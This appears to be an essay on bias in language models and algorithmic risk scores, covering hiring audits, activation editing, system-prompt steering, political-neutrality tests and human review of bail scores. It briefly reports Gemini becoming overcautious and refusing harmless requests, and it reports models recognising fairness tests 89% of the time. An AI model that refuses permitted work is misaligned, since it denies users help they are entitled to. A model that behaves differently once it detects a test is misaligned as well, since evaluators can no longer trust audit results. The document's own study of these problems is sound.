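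Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, on 2,019 pairs of tweets. All three rated the Standard English versions as more articulate and sophisticated. The gaps were mostly small or moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, and larger when they rated both together, as a recruiter comparing applicants might. Naming the dialect often widened the gaps further, which conflicts with the earlier finding that models are more favourable when race is stated explicitly.

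A model can also pass direct tests of prejudice and fail indirect ones. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, first gave GPT-4 questions that invited a stereotyped guess without enough information to answer. It correctly declined to guess 98% of the time. They then asked eight tuned models to match words with groups, for example by writing "Ben" or "Julia" after words about careers and families:

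bias = share of career words matched with Ben + share of family words matched with Julia − 1

A score of 1 means every match follows the stereotype, and 0 means no overall leaning. On average, the models leaned toward the stereotype on 19 of 21 topics. In one reply, GPT-4 matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to assign people to tasks, because decisions matter more than word associations. GPT-4 more often recommended a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an executive's. The bias was weaker in these decisions than in the word test. The models also had to choose between two people with no relevant differences, which few employers would do.

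Newer models can show less bias on the word test if they write out intermediate steps before answering, which developers call reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026) found in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which uses reasoning, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't. But reasoning made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

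### Audits of hiring decisions

Researchers have also repeated the experiments with invented applicants, using language models in place of employers. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the names on information technology résumés to suggest race and sex, then asked models whether to interview each person. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect and edit. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

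With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men. The gaps remained after the researchers removed praise for diversity from one company's description, so that praise didn't explain them.

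Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer who checked only the explanations would not have detected the bias.

Removing names would not be enough, because the models also reacted to membership of alumni groups from historically Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks instead edited the open models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. The method has three steps:

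1. Run the model on texts that differ in the race or sex of the person described, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction u along which the activations of the two groups differ.
3. Whenever the model reads an application, move its activations v to the midpoint b along that direction:

new v = v − (v · u − b)u

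If texts about white people averaged 4 along the direction and texts about Black people averaged 2, every applicant would get 3. The edit reduced every gap to less than 2.5 percentage points, and most to less than one. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Unlike deleting race from an application, the edit also removes much of what the model has inferred about race from proxies. But an employer that rents a closed model can't edit its activations, and the method is suitable only if equal treatment is the right goal.

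Audits from 2026 suggest that the gaps vary by model and are often small. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. The 13 later models either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. The apparent reversal since 2023 depends on a single early model.

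In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 40,726 requests to rate, accept or rank people in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a gap after correction for the number of tests. In rankings, being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as belonging to any group.

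This is encouraging, though names were the only sign of race and sex, and each field had only 12 basic profiles. The prompts were also short, and Karvonen and Marks found their gaps only after adding realistic detail. Obvious tests may also be uninformative. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models several copies of one application under different names and asked what the request was for. The models ranked all the copies equally, and their answers described a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on disguised tests, in which the applications differed in quality.

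### Why some models favour women and Black applicants

Some language models prefer Black applicants, although many people expect them to copy employers' prejudices. One hypothesis is that developers overcorrected when they trained the models to avoid prejudice against disadvantaged groups. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) raises this hypothesis after finding 22 biases in favour of women and 21 in favour of minorities across six models, and none in the other direction. It suggests testing this by comparing base models with their tuned versions.

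In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models profiles of applicants for 177 occupations that stated race, sex and disability. The tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black applicants 8% more often than otherwise identical white applicants. They selected disabled applicants 6% less often. In ten pairs of base and tuned models, tuning multiplied the advantages for women and Black applicants by about five, and the penalty for disabled applicants by about 2.5.

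This is strong evidence that tuning causes most of the preference, but overshooting may not fully explain it. The base models barely responded to anything in the profiles, including qualifications. Tuning increased the weight on qualifications to 3.4 to 4.5 times its earlier level. Much of the growth in the other effects could therefore come from the models starting to use the profiles at all, which would magnify any leaning they already had.

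Tuning doesn't help every disadvantaged group either. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that it shifted decisions towards Black and female applicants but against people over 40, and that the shift against older people was more than twice as large as the one towards Black applicants. Wang and colleagues suggest that the content of the tuning data matters. In the safety data for Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, passages advocating equality were 40% less common for disabled people than for racial groups. This is consistent with developers overcorrecting for the groups they think about most, but data from one model can't establish the cause.

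Alternatively, the models may treat the same record as more impressive when the applicant faced greater obstacles. Wang and colleagues found that tuned models gave women and Black applicants more credit for the same skills and experience. Some employers also judge records this way. These experiments don't include the facts about applicants needed to tell whether this is a sound inference or a bias.

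The preference also depends on the wording of the task. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), most models scored non-white candidates higher when a job advertisement used inclusive language, and a Mistral model scored them lower when the language hinted at exclusion.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model's estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the men. Part of the gap came from adjectives that the researchers added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical adjectives, male names and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models. A salary estimate might accurately reflect that men earn more, but an employer that used it to set an offer would offer women less.

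Under Title VII, a preference for women or Black applicants can be as unlawful as one against them. Kline and colleagues found that a minority of companies accounted for much of the discrimination by human employers, but a language model's bias could spread more widely because thousands of employers could use the same few models. An older or disabled applicant whom one model undervalues might get the same result from every employer that uses it.

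### Steering on purpose

Developers also steer language models deliberately, through tuning and system prompts, which are instructions the model receives before a user's message. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms when users asked for soldiers from 1943. Google stopped it from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

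Google's aim was reasonable, since an image model that copies the web may draw nearly every doctor as a white man. Google intended the weighting but not the result. The bonus for "she" fails in a similar way, because it corrects the share of women among engineers but also makes nine out of ten nurses women.

Changing a system prompt can change a model's answers within minutes, without new training. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July, the published prompt instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days it was praising Hitler. xAI removed that line, but later mostly blamed other instructions, which told Grok not to fear offending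 people and to match the tone of the posts it answered.

That month Grok also told a user that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The *New York Times* reported that by the next day Grok was naming low fertility rates instead. xAI presumably didn't intend Grok to praise Hitler, but it changed this answer deliberately because Musk disliked it.

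### The federal order of July 2025

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, gives an example that closely matches the Gemini images. The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The models must also be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty.

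In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance requiring agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts and obtain basic documents from vendors, such as a summary of how the model was trained and an acceptable use policy. Users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more detail about system prompts, tuning and test results, but vendors generally don't have to hand over the model itself.

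The order relies on a distinction between intended and inherited bias, which is clear in extreme cases. For example, someone who writes a political opinion into a system prompt does so intentionally, while nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen the hidden prejudice against African American English. The preference for Black applicants is harder to classify. Developers probably meant to reduce racism in general, and may never have considered how their tuning would affect hiring.

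Intentional and unintentional bias are even harder to tell apart when the developer knows about the bias. Suppose a developer discovers that its base model leans left on taxation. It can reward answers that lean less, or it can keep the reward neutral, which preserves the leaning. Both are choices. American discrimination law would treat keeping the reward neutral as accepting an effect rather than intending it, but users would still get slanted answers.

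Developers also can't avoid judgments by telling raters to reward accuracy, because raters still need to know whether an answer about abortion should give both sides equal space, report what most doctors think, or decline to take a position. Reasonable people disagree about this, and the order isn't neutral, since it names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma.

Disclosure therefore seems more workable than a ban. A buyer can read a published system prompt and object to it. But publishing the prompt doesn't reveal the thousands of ratings used to tune the model, and a developer could hide a political preference in those ratings. Barocas and Selbst described this kind of concealment as masking.

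### Measuring political even-handedness

Developers have responded partly by publishing their own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI described one with about 500 questions, some neutral and some politically charged, on 100 topics. Another model grades the answers for five faults, such as giving a personal opinion, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

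Anthropic published a different test the next month. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and another for an essay opposing it. A grading model checked whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. Claude Opus 4.1 counted as even-handed on 95% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97%, Grok 4 on 96%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

In both cases, a company chose the questions, defined bias and used its own model as the main grader. A grader may miss a leaning it shares with the model it grades. Anthropic repeated its test with other graders, including one from OpenAI, and got broadly similar results, which reduces this concern. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they could miss the same leanings.

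Paul Röttger and colleagues criticised another common test, the political questionnaire, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They showed that models can give different answers when they no longer have to pick one of the listed options. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models. The judges saw a left-wing slant in most of the models, and less slant when the researchers had told a model to be neutral. Using human judges avoids relying on a model as the grader, but people have political views of their own, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who is wrong about the facts.

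Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that complete political neutrality is impossible and that developers should aim for workable approximations. Treating both sides equally is one approximation. It suits questions about values, such as how much to tax the rich, but works less well when the evidence favours one side. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism could get a perfect score for even-handedness and still mislead readers.

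## Biased people as the judges of biased models

The people who rate a chatbot's answers have political views, and the people who check a hiring or bail model may be prejudiced. According to the fourth premise, any standard for correcting a model comes from people, who may be biased. That is true, but it doesn't make harmful bias hard to remove unless people's biases also distort their corrections.

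### Where people set the standard

Designers set a standard when they choose what a model should predict, as some did when they used medical costs as a measure of illness. Managers whose reviews become labels and people who rate chatbot answers also set standards. Auditors choose which groups to compare and how large a gap to worry about. A judge or recruiter may also review individual results, and Colorado's new law will let some people request such a review.

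The damage human bias does depends on where it enters. A prejudiced reviewer affects only the cases they handle, while a badly chosen target affects every case, and reviewers may miss it because each result looks sensible on its own. An auditor who compares results only by race and sex won't discover that a model marks down people over 40.

### Whether reviewers catch a model's bias

Many supporters of risk scores in criminal courts argue that judges make the final decision and can tell when to rely on a score. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested this idea on 554 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Green and Chen first built a model to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. They built it from the records of 47,141 defendants whom American courts had released before trial, using age,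 type of offence and past record, but not race or sex.

Each participant read profiles of 25 defendants, which did mention race and sex, and estimated the same chance. Participants earned more for better estimates, and a randomly chosen group also saw the model's score. Green and Chen marked each estimate like this:

accuracy = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. A false alarm is a defendant who kept the terms but whose estimate fell in the high-risk half of the scale.

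| Who made the estimate | Average accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model's score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. None of these results is impressive, because someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.75, and someone who answered 30% every time would get about 0.79 if defendants broke the terms as often as in the full data.

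People also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. Green and Chen measured how far it moved them:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average without it) / (model's score − average without it)

The score's influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants when it was lower than people's own estimates, but 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants when it was higher. A score ten points above someone's own estimate would therefore raise that estimate by 6.8 points for a Black defendant and 5.4 points for a white one.

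Participants also rated 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones as riskier than the model did. This seems to be partly double counting, since people added risk for earlier arrests and convictions that the model had already counted, and these were more common among the Black defendants. Once the researchers adjusted for such facts, race had no clear link with whether people went above the model's score, though it still affected how strongly a higher score influenced them.

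Participants' ratings of the model's fairness were unrelated to the racial gap in false alarms among the defendants they saw, and the more confident they were in their own estimates, the worse they tended to do. But 25 defendants would include only about two false alarms by the model, so even a careful, unprejudiced reviewer would struggle to see a pattern. Auditors with thousands of cases could see one much more easily.

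In a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tried to help reviewers do better. They asked 1,156 people to judge 40 bail cases each and 732 people to judge 40 loan cases each. Some participants made their own estimate before seeing the score, some read which facts had raised or lowered the score, and some learned the true outcome after every case.

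People were most accurate when they made an estimate first. In the bail cases, people who learned the outcomes did no better than people who never saw a score. None of the changes removed racial bias in how people used the bail scores. The loan records didn't include race, so the researchers couldn't check for racial bias there.

Judges, unlike online volunteers, have training and meet the defendants, but the evidence from real courts isn't reassuring. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every decision about release before trial. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. Green and Chen cite an analysis that found no effect on racial disparities, and their later paper cites another that found judges' use of the scores had widened them.

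Results from child protection are more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who decide which reports about children to investigate. After they began using a risk score, they investigated a slightly smaller share of reports about Black children and a slightly larger share of those about white children. Staff also didn't worsen racial disparities by following the tool's advice selectively. The study compared decisions before and after the score was introduced, so something else may have caused the change.

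*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field trial that gave child protection workers a tool's risk scores for some children and withheld them for others. The tool predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, which depends partly on officials' own decisions, so its scores could pass on those officials' biases. Even so, among children with below-average risk scores, racial disparities in harm were smaller when workers had the tool.

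### When people adopt a model's bias

A reviewer can also pick up a bias from the model. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), cited in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), reports that biased hiring recommendations from language models changed people's decisions. If so, a recruiter's approval of a recommendation is weak evidence that it was fair, since the recruiter might have chosen differently without seeing it.

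Bias picked up in this way can affect people's own judgments. In a series of experiments with 1,401 participants for *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot found that interacting with biased AI systems made people more biased, and that the effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with each other. According to The Debrief, participants were less influenced when told that the judgments came from another person. The researchers suspect that people have come to expect AI to be more accurate.

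This could create a loop like the one in policing, but one that works by changing people's judgments. Slightly biased people label the data, the model learns and strengthens their bias, and people who use the model then produce labels that are more biased for the next model. But Glickman told The Debrief that using accurate AI improved people's judgments, so a corrected model might make its users less biased.

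A score can also change what people care about. Judges deciding on bail have to weigh the risk of release against the defendant's liberty. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) raises the concern that a risk score makes officials give more weight to risk and less to other values. If so, choosing a narrow target for a model to predict could also narrow the standard that reviewers apply.

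Letting the model decide alone wouldn't necessarily be better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) note in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that people who override a model may be using valuable information it lacks, or may be reintroducing human bias and error.

### Why a model may be easier to correct

Sendhil Mullainathan helped run both the résumé experiment with Black-sounding and white-sounding names and the study of the health-cost model. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), he argues that the model's bias was far easier to find and repair than the employers'. The résumé experiment took months of faxing applications and setting up voicemail accounts, and still couldn't show which employers were at fault. With the health model, the researchers could in effect test what it would do with each of a huge number of patients.

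The model was also easier to repair. Its manufacturer helped develop a less biased version, but nobody could do the same for hundreds of hiring managers. Mullainathan notes that training people to overcome implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best. In the talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019), he adds that Amazon scrapped its biased hiring model but kept the human hiring process the model had learned from.

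*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) applies this argument to the law. If a lawyer asks a manager whether a rejected woman would have got the job if she were a man, the manager may lie or may not know. If a model scored her, an investigator can change the applicant's sex, run the model again and compare the scores, much as Joe Collier did at St George's. The investigator can also find out what the model learned to predict and which features it had. Investigators need to run the model because reading its code usually doesn't show what it will do.

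Records like these can help explain a disparity. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, split the difference between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in true outcomes + gap in label errors + gap in the model's own errors

Suppose an employer's model predicts that group B will perform ten points worse than group A. Four points might be a real difference, five might come from managers who mark B down, and one might come from having too few examples of B. Better labels and more data could remove six points. Reducing the other four might require better schools or training. The employer would still need evidence from outside its records to find out how the ten points divide.

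This kind of testing weakens the fourth premise, because a biased person can do it. Someone who prefers male applicants can still see that a score dropped by five points when only the applicant's sex changed. The tester's values still affect which facts they choose to change and whether they consider the drop wrong.

### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of a model with human judges. New York judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial were legally supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. The paper often calls this outcome "crime", although missing court is very different from committing a robbery.

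The data in the 2017 working paper by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues cover 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on defendants' ages, current charges and past records, but not their race. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

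This doesn't prove that a model would do better, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers dealt with these missing outcomes in three ways:

1. They compared lenient and strict judges, to whom courts had assigned cases almost at random. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released and let the model choose whom to jail, riskiest first. Stricter judges jailed an extra 13 percentage points of defendants on average and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. The model could match that reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more. This needs no guess about jailed people, because the lenient judges had released everyone the model chose from.
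2. They estimated what would happen if the model also released people whom judges had jailed. For this, they assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.
3. They tested how much that assumption mattered. Judges can see things that the records leave out, such as a gang tattoo. The researchers therefore tried a worst case, in which every extra person released beyond the share that the most lenient judges released at the same risk level would miss court.

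Under the second method, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. In the worst case, these reductions were still substantial, at 14.4% and 18.5%.

The effect on racial disparity depended on what the researchers asked the model to do. All the rules in this table jail the same number of people:

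| Rule | Reduction in missed court dates | Black share of people jailed | Hispanic share of people jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | None | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Model, by risk alone | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| Model, keeping the judges' racial mix | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Model, releasing every group at the same rate | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |

Ranking people by risk alone slightly increased the Black share of those jailed. Releasing every racial group at the same rate lowered it to the Black share of all defendants, and lost less than two percentage points of the improvement. But this rule uses race, which could be unlawful. If a city instead used the model to jail fewer people, about nine in ten of the people spared jail would probably be Black or Hispanic, because those groups make up most of the jail population.

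The researchers also tested the approach on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large American counties, where judges usually consider the risk of new arrests as well as missed court dates. The estimated gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail. *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, from Courthouse News, describes a later study of New York in which Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. The estimate doesn't show that most judges make such mistakes.

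These gains also assume that judges would always follow the model, which Kentucky's judges did not. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, eight randomly chosen judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Their decisions matched the guidelines much more often than those of eight judges who hadn't seen them, but that is still far from following the guidelines every time.

Bail is an unusually favourable case because the decision legally depends on a single outcome, which courts record for everyone they release. The researchers warn against using the same approach for sentencing, where judges also consider punishment, deterrence and remorse. Even for bail, a model may rely on past arrests, which partly reflect where police chose to patrol.

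### Obstacles to correcting a model

Testing a model is easy only for someone who has access to it. Mullainathan said in the talk that researchers very rarely get to study a commercial algorithm from the inside. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company behind COMPAS refuses to reveal how the tool weighs defendants' answers, so outsiders can examine only its results. Those results were enough to start a major dispute, but not to find out what caused the gap. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) develops methods for measuring discrimination by bail algorithms when some outcomes are missing, but outsiders still need data to use them.

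Mullainathan and the legal scholars accept this objection. They want the law to require companies to store their training data and design choices so that investigators can examine them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

A model can also do more damage than one person before anyone corrects it. Mullainathan said that health systems were applying models like the one in the cost study to more than 120 million people in the United States, while a prejudiced doctor might treat a few thousand. This reach also makes fixing a model more valuable, because one update can improve every later decision, but the update doesn't help people the old version already turned away.

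The owner of a biased model may not want to fix it. The health model's manufacturer cooperated, and Mullainathan takes this as a sign of an honest mistake. Rambachan and colleagues point out that cost may instead have been the right target for hospitals and insurers but the wrong one for society. A company in that position could understand the bias and have a financial reason to keep it. We can learn little about how often this happens from one cooperative manufacturer.

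Problems of access and incentives would remain even if every reviewer were unbiased. They are good reasons to doubt that companies will correct their models, but they don't show that biased people can't correct them.

The need for an agreed target is closer to the fourth premise. Few people object to giving extra medical help to the sickest patients, so the health researchers had a clear aim. People disagree much more about whether a court should release every racial group at the same rate or rank defendants by risk alone. The bail study can show how many missed court dates each choice would lead to, but not which choice is better. Knowing these numbers may still improve the debate, since judges already balance these aims without anyone having to state how.

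### What biased judges can still correct

Even if every judge is biased, it doesn't follow that no correction is possible. Suppose four managers review people from group B whose work deserves 60 points out of 100, and give them 48, 54, 58 and 64. Each rating has three parts:

rating = deserved score + shared bias + individual bias

The average rating is 56, so the managers share a bias of −4. Their individual biases of −8, −2, +2 and +8 cancel out, so averaging reduces the largest error from 12 points to 4, even though every manager is biased.

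The employer can also compare the managers and see that the harshest gives 16 points less than the most generous. But the comparison can't reveal the four points of bias they share, because the ratings would be the same if the work deserved 56 and the managers had no shared bias. Adding more managers with the same shared bias wouldn't help.

The bail study found something similar for errors of prediction, though these needn't involve racial prejudice. A second model, trained to imitate the judges' decisions, did better than the judges. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. The imitating model could have achieved the same reduction by jailing 4.7 points more, and the model trained on missed court dates by jailing 2.8 points more.

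Imitating the judges probably helped because it smoothed out whatever made them treat similar defendants differently, such as a defendant's appearance or a judge's mood. Individual judges were also inconsistent, since models trained on one judge's decisions still did better than the judges. But the judges largely agreed on how to rank defendants by the facts in their files, so imitating them also copied any mistakes they shared. Correcting those mistakes required a record of what defendants had actually done.

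Researchers checked the judges this way using missed court dates, and the health model using chronic illnesses. Both measures were imperfect, but they didn't simply repeat the judgment being checked.

No such record exists for checking moral standards. People who share a moral blind spot may never test how a model treats the group they overlook, and they may consider a gap normal if someone else reports it. People with different experiences can suggest tests that the designers didn't think of, but they can't help with a blind spot that everyone shares.

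Removing harmful bias entirely is therefore much harder than reducing it below the human level. To show that a model has no harmful bias, someone would have to check every relevant group, trust the measurements and settle which disadvantages are wrongful. An investigator can test whether the model is less biased than the people it would replace by comparing their decisions on the same cases, using a stated measure. In the bail simulation, the model that released every group at the same rate produced a smaller racial disparity in jailing than the judges did, while the model that used risk alone produced a slightly larger one.

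If people will keep making the final decisions, the useful comparison is between people with the model and people without it. In Green and Chen's first experiment, seeing the model's score reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, closing about 39% of the gap with the model's own rate for each group. People who saw the score still wrongly rated 18.3% of Black defendants high-risk, compared with 9.0% of white defendants.
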